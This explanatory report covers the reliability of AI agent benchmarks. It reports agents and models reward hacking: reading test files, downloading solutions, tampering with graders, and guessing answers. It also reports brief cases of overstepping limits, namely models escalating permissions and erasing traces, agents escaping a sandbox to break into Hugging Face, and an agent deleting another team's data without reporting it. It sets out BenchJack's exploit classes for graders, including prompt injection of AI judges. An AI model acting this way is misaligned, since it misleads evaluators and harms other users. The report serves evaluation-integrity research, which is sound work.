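Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was too small to be meaningful. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reproduces Google's table, which lists the model first with 89.4%, ahead of Opus 5 with 89.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 88.8%. In a test of 445 runs, the 0.3-point lead over Opus 5 is about one run. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the model 90.8%, so Google's own two figures differ by more than that lead.

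An outside test may have produced a much lower score. IntuitionLabs cites 81.3% from the testing company Vals AI, but took the figure from a website that collects benchmark results. The figure is weak evidence until someone compares the two sets of run conditions.

OpenAI reported scores of 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Vellum. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads as small as this 1.9-point one, although it based that advice on version 2.0.

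Astra's lead also depends on which configuration of Anthropic's model it is compared with. Anthropic sells the same model with looser safeguards to approved customers under the name Mythos 5.1. TechSpot reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, 3.2 points above Astra.

According to R&D World, safeguards lowered the previous generation's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, which uses the same model, scored 84.3%. When a safety filter intervened during a Fable 5 run, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over. Mythos 5's score is the better measure of what the model can do, but most customers would get performance closer to Fable 5's.

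Readers can still draw some conclusions from these tables. Anthropic reported that scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 42.0% for Fable 5 to 55.8% for Fable 5.1. If it tested both models in the same way, the 13.8-point improvement is more than twice the largest hardware effect it had measured on version 2.0. But readers can't tell from the tables which of the four companies had the best coding agent that week.

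A score is much easier to use when it is reported with its run conditions. According to an online summary of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% in Terminus 2, over 445 attempts with the standard time limits and between one and three times the recommended hardware. With these details, an outsider who can use the model could repeat the test. According to the same summary, OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 came from a specialised harness, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

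### Agents that had the answers

Documented conditions would not have exposed the most serious problem with the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Stein and colleagues searched the published trajectories with Meerkat, a tool for examining large numbers of agent runs. They found that the top three entries had given their agents privileged information. (Meerkat also led them to a problem with results for USACO, a set of programming-contest tasks, which a later section covers.)

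Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, scored 82.9%. It read the files containing the task's tests in 415 of the 429 trajectories (97%) that Stein and colleagues examined. These files should not be in the container while the agent works, because they can reveal requirements that the instructions omit, such as the exact output the grader expects.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that QuantFlow's setup had uploaded each task's test folder along with the agent. The maintainers say QuantFlow told them this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the official submission. The maintainers removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited the company to resubmit.

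Pilot's real ability is unknown because only 14 trajectories were free of test files, far too few to estimate its score without them. Pilot still failed at least 46 of the runs in which it read the tests, and it might have solved many of the tasks without reading them.

ForgeCode had scored 81.8%. Its harness begins each run by creating AGENTS.md, a file of notes for the model. Many coding agents use such a file to store a project's conventions. The maintainers found that in several cases ForgeCode's agent had downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in the file, so the model had the answer when it started work.

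### Estimating ForgeCode's score without the answers

Stein and colleagues replaced the affected ForgeCode runs with clean ones to estimate how the agent would have done without the answers. ForgeCode's score fell to about 71.7%, and by their count it dropped from first place to fourteenth. The count presumably leaves out Pilot, whose original score was higher than ForgeCode's.

The drop from 81.8% to 71.7% means about 45 fewer passes in 445 runs, equivalent to nine tasks with five attempts each. This estimate is more informative than counting every affected run as a failure, because the agent would probably have solved some of those tasks anyway.

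Suppose that 60 successful runs had used a downloaded solution and that the agent would have passed 15 of them without it. Replacing all 60 with representative clean runs would remove 45 passes and lower the score by 10.1 points. Giving all 60 a zero would lower it by 13.5 points, which would be a suitable penalty but would underestimate the agent's ability.

The estimate assumes that the replacement runs matched the originals in everything except the leaked answers. If they used a different model version, time limit or harness setting, some of the 10-point drop could have another cause. If they had no AGENTS.md file, the model would also have lost any legitimate notes in it, and the estimate would be too low. If the search missed some contaminated runs, the estimate would be too high.

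ForgeCode's fall of 13 places is less certain than its fall in score. Thirteen entries within ten points of each other are less than a point apart on average, so a small error in the estimate could move ForgeCode by several places. The new rank could also be wrong if the entries that overtook ForgeCode had similar problems.

Even with these uncertainties, the original 81.8% seems hard to justify, because it counted as the agent's own work some passing runs that had started with the solution.

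### Cheating and reward hacking

The maintainers distinguish cheating by submitters from reward hacking by models. They define cheating as altering the benchmark to give the agent an advantage, or supplying information about specific tasks. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task is meant to measure. The most common example on Terminal-Bench is an agent looking up a solution online.

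Under the new rules, a run with reward hacking scores zero, but the rest of the submission still counts. Cheating gets the whole submission removed, and the maintainers decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again.

Cheating under this definition does not have to be deliberate. The maintainers list OB-1's changed time limits as cheating, although they had attributed them to a misunderstanding. They also list Pilot's test files and a more serious finding, that OB-1's program contained encrypted copies of solutions. The maintainers removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. It is unclear from the maintainers' notice whether the entry that regained first place in September 2025 already contained the solutions.

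An encrypted answer is harder to explain as a mistake than a stray test folder, because someone had to collect the solutions and encrypt them. In both cases, the score doesn't measure what the agent could do with the instructions alone.

The maintainers list ForgeCode under cheating, but they gave the affected runs a zero, which is the penalty for reward hacking. It was reward hacking if the model decided by itself to search for a solution, and cheating if the company designed the harness to fetch solutions. The harness creates the file at the start of every run, so its instructions for that step would be the best evidence of which occurred.

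### What published trajectories made possible

The cases against Pilot and ForgeCode depended on trajectories that outsiders could read. The final scores looked plausible, and a reader could not have told from a figure of 82.9% that the agent had opened the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar example from SWE-bench. After users discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's later history, they could check published logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

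NIST suggests that testers with secret tasks publish trajectories for a representative subset, so that outsiders can look for cheating while the other tasks stay hidden. Outsiders can't do this check when a launch table is published without any trajectories.

Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing run. The maintainers announced that an AI judge would examine all of these runs for reward hacking and that submitters could challenge its decisions. They also said they would publish the judge so companies could check their entries before submitting them. Publishing the judge makes the process fairer, but it also lets a dishonest submitter adjust an agent until the judge no longer flags its runs.

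Some cheating is hard to see in a trajectory. If a harness decrypts a solution internally and passes it to the model under a harmless-looking name, the trajectory might show only an agent that works unusually quickly. The harness usually writes the trajectory too, and a later section examines whether outsiders can trust that record.

Blocking internet access would stop agents from downloading solutions and prevent some defects that appear when outside software changes. But many tasks involve installing software or using online services, which are ordinary parts of command-line work. The maintainers have kept internet access, but they removed two tasks from version 4.0 because the solutions had become public.

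## The BenchJack audit: high scores with no task solved

On Terminal-Bench, Pilot and ForgeCode received answers through their own harnesses. An agent in an unmodified harness can also score highly without solving the tasks if the benchmark's grader is weak. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley built BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for weaknesses of this kind. Its exploits produced near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

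### How the auditor works

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a coding agent that follows a fixed procedure. BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then checks for eight classes of flaw and lists the tasks that each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official starting program and revises it to raise the score.

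When a benchmark comes with a working harness, the exploit uses that harness but replaces the model with a small program that returns prepared replies. The resulting score therefore doesn't measure any model's ability.

The exploit must not change the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information and actions available to a real model during the test. These rules exclude submission cheating, such as uploading the test files with the agent.

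Two of the exploits seem not to follow the rules strictly. MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and the exploit downloaded the original public data to work out the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. WebArena tests the use of websites, and an AI judge grades the answers on some of its tasks. The program that replaced the model also replaced the judge, which a real model could not do. The 100% result on WebArena may overstate what a real agent could achieve with this exploit. This problem does not affect the 335 of WebArena's 812 tasks that use only text matching.

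### Eight classes of flaw

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers, in a local file or online |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as a program |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge treats part of the agent's answer as instructions |
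| Weak string matching | The grader accepts a text that contains the right answer among many wrong ones |
| Gaps in grading logic | Some path through the grader gives credit without checking the work |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader takes the result from a file or log that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not require, such as full control of its container |

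The SWE-bench Verified grader restores the official test files before running them, but keeps other files that the agent's patch has added. One added file can change the results that the test program reports, and the grader accepts the changed results. This problem is different from the faulty unit tests that OpenAI found in the same benchmark, and even perfect tests would not prevent it.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. This total is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because most flaws affect either one task or every task. A single isolation failure can expose a whole benchmark, while dozens of faults in individual tasks may barely change the score. The ten exploits used only some of the flaws, so the total also includes flaws that BenchJack identified in the code but never showed to be exploitable.

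Some of these problems were already known. Zhu's *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

### Eight benchmarks in April, ten in May

The Berkeley team's posts report different totals. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes an earlier auditor that examined 13 benchmarks and produced 45 working exploits. Another post, which attracted wide attention in April 2026, covered eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploits scored 100% or almost 100% on six of the eight, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

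The May paper covers ten benchmarks, five of which were also in the April post: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The team dropped GAIA and two others and added five. The exploit for OSWorld improved from 73% to 100%. The Substack writer harryfloyd counts seven classes of flaw in the April post, against eight in the paper.

"Nine of ten" is slightly generous, because the exploits scored above 98% on eight benchmarks, while the one for SkillsBench, a coding benchmark, passed 79 of 88 tasks, or 89.8%. The paper acknowledges AgentBench as the exception, with 300 of 903 tasks passed. It also gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks in one place and 241 in another. The main finding still holds, since the exploits worked on most or all of the tasks in nine benchmarks.

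### What a possible exploit says about a real score

The audit shows that an agent could get a high score without ability, but not that any agent on a leaderboard did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that real models might find them hard to construct. Some readers, including the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), who wrote in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* that they measure "well, nothing", took the April results to mean that benchmark scores are worthless, which the audit does not establish.

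The published scores are also good evidence against widespread use of such exploits. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from under 40% to almost 90%, and larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same company. An agent with an exploit that works on every task would score close to 100% whatever the size of its model. However, an agent that cheated on five of the 89 tasks would not stand out.

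Models can sometimes build serious exploits by themselves. Buntz reports that when Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not solve a task directly, it wrote an exploit that gained extra permissions and then erased itself. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, to look for answers to a security test. These cases show that some models have the skill to cheat, but estimating how often they do so requires searching through many ordinary runs.

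### How often agents cheat

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool in 2025 to search its old test transcripts for cheating. People then checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it worked in practice, even if the model broke no explicit rule.

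Successful cheating was rare on two of the three benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found published solutions online in at least 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they copied from newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and wrote patches that merely satisfied the tests in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular security hole. Some agents instead overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding.

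These averages combine models that behaved differently. Of the five models that attempted SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini wrote all five patches that merely satisfied the tests, and o3 was responsible for both cases of copying newer code. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing, and all of them tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but the grader restored the original files.

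In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often newer models tried to cheat, using an AI monitor that may also have missed cases. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 security-test runs (14.1%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. AISI says it checks the runs behind its published scores by hand so that cheating does not affect them.

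The widest range of cheating rates comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which published its first results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

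### Why the rates cannot be subtracted from a score

Subtracting Gray Swan's 62.8% from Google's 89.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would leave 26.6%, but that number would be meaningless. The amount that cheating adds to a score is

r × (p − q)

where r is the share of the benchmark's runs in which the agent cheated, p is the pass rate of those runs, and q is the pass rate they would have had without cheating. Gray Swan's figure is not r for Terminal-Bench, and it contains no information about p or q there.

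The difference between p and q can be small. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that the model copied the answer from the project's history in 24.4% of runs. The corrected score was 76.2%, only 5.2 points lower, so p − q was about 0.21. In most of the runs where the model copied, cheating did not change the result, so subtracting all 24.4 points would give too low a score (57.0%).

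Failed attempts at cheating don't raise the score. If an agent guesses at an answer, gets it wrong and then solves the task properly, its run counts towards the rate of attempted cheating, but its pass is legitimate.

Gray Swan also counts behaviour unrelated to fooling a grader. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Such an agent is dangerous to use, but the example is not evidence of an inflated benchmark score.

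The rate of cheating varies greatly with the circumstances, even for the same kind of behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. CAISI's *Background* describes another experiment, in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. A rate measured on impossible tasks would greatly overestimate cheating on a benchmark that the model can mostly solve.

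Measuring how much cheating raised a particular score requires that benchmark's own trajectories. The best method is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, much as Stein and colleagues did when they replaced ForgeCode's runs. Cheats are easier to count if the tester plants loopholes that automatically record when they are used. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts Terminal-Bench in this way, so identifying a cheat doesn't require a human reader or an AI judge.

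Gray Swan's rates still help readers decide which scores to check first. If a benchmark has a known loophole and the trajectories are unpublished, a high score from Gemini 3.8 Flash deserves more suspicion than the same score from GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How far repairs worked

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again to look for a new exploit. The table shows the share of tasks that an exploit could pass before any repairs and after one round of repairs.

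| Benchmark | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 94.6% |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80.0% |
| NetArena | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23.4% |
| AgentBench | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 7.9% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6.4% |

The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but on six benchmarks BenchJack soon found new ones that either worked nearly as well or succeeded on most of the tasks. The team continued with the four benchmarks that had improved most. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Three of the four had started near 100% and AgentBench at about a third, although the paper summarises the result as a fall from near 100%.

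Most of the benchmarks that were hard to fix had a fault in their basic design. On FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench, the agent has full control of the container it shares with the grader, so it can tamper with whatever a repair adds. The repair to Terminal-Bench marked the real test output with a secret code, but the agent could still replace the program that produced the output. Preventing this requires running the grader in a separate container. MLE-bench has a different problem. Its hidden answers come from public data, so no change to the grader can make them secret.

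Separating the grading from the agent partly protected SWE-bench Pro. Its repaired version interprets the test results outside the agent's container and cuts off network access. BenchJack then found no working exploit for the 465 tasks in languages other than Python, but it could still pass 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) because the tests still ran alongside the agent's code.

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, though a better auditor might. Wang and colleagues also measured only whether exploits still worked, not whether legitimate solutions still passed. Some could now fail, because the repaired SWE-bench Verified rejects any patch that changes certain configuration files, and a real bug fix sometimes has to change them.

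CAISI faced a similar trade-off over internet access. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI took its coding tests entirely offline but still allows software installation and access to selected websites in its security tests, where agents had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

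## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what independent reruns settle

BenchJack's exploits produced false scores in the benchmarks' official graders, so an outsider who reran those tests could have recorded the same scores. Reruns are better at exposing lucky peak scores and undisclosed run conditions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by Princeton University researchers, tests many agents independently of the companies that make the models. Outsiders have since found errors in HAL's own results, some that overstated agents' performance and some that understated it.

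### One testing system for many agents

Before HAL, few published results allowed a fair comparison between models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of their chosen models in the same harness.

HAL's testing software runs outside the agent's harness and accepts any harness that can take a task and return an answer, so the team can test many models in one harness or one model in several. The software starts the virtual machines, records every call to the model, adds up the cost and passes the answer to the benchmark's grader. Using hundreds of machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

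The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper agent was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, two pairings of model and harness scored only two points apart, but one cost $1,577 and the other $171.

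Surprisingly, higher reasoning effort often failed to improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons of the same model at two effort levels, and in 21 of them the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. Their abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Even if effort made no difference, chance would produce an equal or lower score more than half the time, so the count doesn't show that more effort usually reduces accuracy.

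The effect also varied by model. HAL's leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 51.1% without extended reasoning and at no more than 42.2% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored at most 17.8% with low effort and at least 26.7% with high effort. Opus 4.1's drop was four tasks, and 47 of the leaderboard's 49 rows come from a single run. "High" effort for Anthropic's models meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. The finding may not apply to newer models. GPT-6 Astra gained 45 points between low and maximum effort in ARC Prize's standard harness.

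### Reruns, regrades and reanalysis

Outsiders can check a score in three ways, which catch different errors.

| Check | What the outsider does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the agent again | A lucky peak score, undisclosed run conditions, a changed model | Faults in the tasks, harness or grader that affect both runs |
| Regrade | Scores the saved trajectories again | Grader errors, runs that the grader skipped | Leaked answers, luck in the original run |
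| Reanalysis | Studies the saved records for something other than the score | Leaked answers, cheating, wrong costs | Anything that the records omit |

Kapoor and colleagues reanalyzed their own runs. A language model searched the logs from four of the nine benchmarks, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. The search found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. It also found that one harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples that included real test tasks. The team withdrew that harness's results from HAL. They had already paid for the runs, and repeating them with that harness would have given the model the same examples.

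USACO was not among those four benchmarks. HAL's *USACO* page describes it as 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Stein and colleagues, who found the contaminated Terminal-Bench submissions with their Meerkat tool, also found that a HAL harness inserted full solutions for 107 of these problems. HAL's main USACO harness retrieves material from a memory, which may be how the solutions reached the model.

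The leak covered 107 problems, or 35% of the benchmark. Suppose one model can solve 40% of the problems unaided and another 60%, and both pass all the leaked ones. They would score about 61% and 74%, so both scores would be too high and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 13. Another laboratory using the same harness would get the same misleading result.

### The 13-point gap on TAU-bench Airline

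HAL also published scores that were too low. In TAU-bench Airline, the agent changes flight reservations for a customer played by another model. HAL ran nine models in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which HAL built for several benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution involves looking up or changing something in the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

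Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the gap between the general-purpose and specialised harnesses on TAU-bench Airline came from the grading. Before that finding, a reader could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose harnesses are much less accurate. HAL's other results also favoured the specialised harness, which won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

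The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The customer usually did not send the stop signal, so the grader never examined the database and HAL stored a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

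Liu regraded the agents without running them again, by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a copy of the database and applying the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two tied. A rerun with HAL's software would have skipped the same kind of conversation and repeated the error.

The tie is an average, and the results differ considerably by model. After the regrade, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% in Generalist and 49% in Tool-Calling, while o3 scored 38% and 49%. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points that could be due to chance.

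The benchmark's rule is also lenient. An agent passes a task that only requires looking something up as long as it leaves the database unchanged, and most of Generalist's gain came from such tasks. On tasks that require changing the database, Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are convincing because all 23 newly passed conversations contain the required change. The regrade therefore shows that the harnesses score equally well under the same rule, but it is weaker evidence that they would serve customers equally well.

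### Wrong costs, foreign actions and unstable regrades

Liu found three more errors in HAL and in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench with its own leaderboard. None produced an error message or an obviously impossible number.

HAL counted some costs twice. When a harness called a model through a software library, the log could contain one entry for the library's call and another for the call to the model company, both with the same usage figures. HAL added the two together. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 appeared as $149.98 instead of $74.99.

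This error doubled the costs in some rows but not others, which distorts comparisons between them. Liu did not analyse the logs for Online Mind2Web, where one agent cost nine times as much as another. If HAL doubled only the larger of those two costs, the true ratio would be about 4.6. The cheaper agent would still be much cheaper, but smaller cost differences on the leaderboard could disappear or reverse.

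HAL's saved trajectories also contained actions that the agent had not taken. The TAU-bench grader runs the reference solution to work out the correct final state of the database, and the software added those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found these added steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but its list showed the complete correct solution. Any study of how agents solve tasks that relied on these records would have included some of the grader's steps.

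The remaining error occurred when people regraded old τ²-bench trajectories with newer software. For four files from a telephone-support test, the program failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, which lowered the scores by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual steps but still produced a final score. Even a correct, announced repair to the grading of τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Regrading can therefore introduce errors, and the new scores are comparable only with scores from the same version of the grader.

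Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive. HAL's airline page now lists Generalist's scores as a lower bound, and its benchmark pages carry a warning about the costs. The original numbers and trajectories are unchanged. The maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied by 3 November, so maintainers have confirmed only the HAL errors.

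Liu's audit needed a correction too. To determine whether the grader had run, the first version looked for the reference solution only at the end of each record, so it missed 73 Generalist conversations where the solution appeared in the middle. Liu published the correction and the code. The errors were discovered only because HAL had released its logs, including the raw model calls that let Liu separate the agent's actions from the grader's.

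### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

HAL first reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with the CORE-Agent harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and got a much higher score. HAL checked the result and published it in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The first 36 points of the increase came from the harness. Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, or 77.8%. Each figure comes from one run, but a difference of 16 tasks is too large to be plausible as luck. HAL's pages for the benchmark and for *Claude Code* show that the change of harness also reordered Anthropic's models:

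| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last. HAL suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hindered more capable models. The first explanation cannot be complete, because the older Sonnet 4 also gained 13 points. HAL had assumed that running all models in one harness would allow fair comparisons, and it acknowledged that this assumption may no longer hold.

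The rest of the increase came from manual grading. CORE-Bench had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. If the results were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. HAL marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which required a data set that was no longer online.

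The final score was 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. That is seven more passes than before the review, although HAL marked eight answers as correct. Either one of the eight had already passed, or the grader had passed the task that HAL later removed. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

The 95.5% score is not directly comparable to the others on the leaderboard, because HAL lists a manually corrected score only for this run. The grader probably rejected some correct answers from other agents too. The announcement doesn't mention a similar check for wrong answers among the 35 original passes. Comparing 42.2% with 77.8% is fairer, since both scores came from the automatic grader.

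HAL's original 42% was a real result for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but it was far too low as an estimate of what the model could do, even though it came from an independent tester. Grading errors like these were harder to notice when the benchmark was new. The best agents then solved about 20% of the tasks, so few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

### Whether another harness gives the same ranking

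The reordering of Anthropic's models raises the question of how often two harnesses agree about which models are better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this from 29,923 HAL runs. Their measure ranges from 0, for no agreement between the rankings, to 1, for complete agreement. It is

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n)

where n is the number of tasks. M is the variance in general ability between models, and T is the variance that arises because models are good at different tasks. H is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining variation, including luck. As n grows, the terms divided by n disappear and the measure approaches M/(M + H). More tasks therefore can't remove the disagreement between harnesses.

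Agreement was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). Both intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so agreement probably does differ between the two benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, it could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. HAL's data include only two harnesses for Online Mind2Web and three for CORE-Bench Hard, too few to show much about harnesses in general.

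CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement even though the harness changed Opus 4.5's score a lot. Both can be true because the measure covers 34 models, whose scores range from about 4% to 78%. Two harnesses can produce the same split between strong and weak models but a different order for the best four. The measure also ignores changes that raise or lower every model's score equally.

Rankings of complete agents, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 on the same scale. Rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. HAL's leaderboard is therefore better suited to choosing a complete agent than to choosing a model for a different harness. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over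 nine different benchmarks would raise it more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

A reliable ranking can still be wrong. Hardy and colleagues worked from HAL's recorded passes and failures. If the grader consistently skipped one harness's conversations, they would count the resulting zeros as a real difference between agents.

Differences between harnesses are also easy to confuse with luck when a test is small. Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, ran three models in four harnesses on 15 retail tasks from TAU-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by 0.267, or four tasks. They then repeated one test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under identical settings, and the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks changed from a fail to a pass. The other 13 results stayed the same. Someone who had changed the harness between those runs might have attributed the 13-point gain to the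 new harness.

### What an outsider needs for a rerun

A rerun is only informative if the outsider can reproduce the original conditions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, whose audit gave eight agent benchmark papers an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure, looked for five kinds of information:

| Information | Details to publish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, list of tasks, version of the grader |
| Harness | Name and version, instructions to the model, tools, stopping rule, exact software image |
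| Model settings | Model name, date of the run, randomness settings, output limit, number of attempts and how the score combines them |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and price |
| Failures | How many runs failed for each reason, task by task |

An outsider can attempt a rerun without the last two, but they help explain why its result differs from the original. Four papers on older question-and-answer and programming benchmarks averaged 0.66. The harness category, which did not apply to the older papers, raised the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it had the opposite effect. In their own figures, the agent papers averaged 0.44 for the harness and would score about 0.36 overall without it. The two groups differed most in cost reporting.

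Several papers identified the software environment by a label such as "latest", which is not enough to identify the version because its owner can later attach the label to different software. A digest, a code calculated from the software's contents, identifies one exact version. The date of a run also matters, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

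Disclosing all five items would not have revealed HAL's skipped grading. Liu recommends also publishing the share of runs that reached the grader. A reader who saw "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known not to compare that score with one from a harness whose runs were almost all graded. Liu's other recommendations are to label every recorded action with its source and to publish a task-by-task comparison whenever the grader changes.

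Regrades and reanalysis require the trajectories. HAL publishes them encrypted, along with a program to decrypt them, so anyone can read them. Reruns also require access to the model, and the next section covers ways to check a model that its developer keeps private.

### When a developer and an outsider agree

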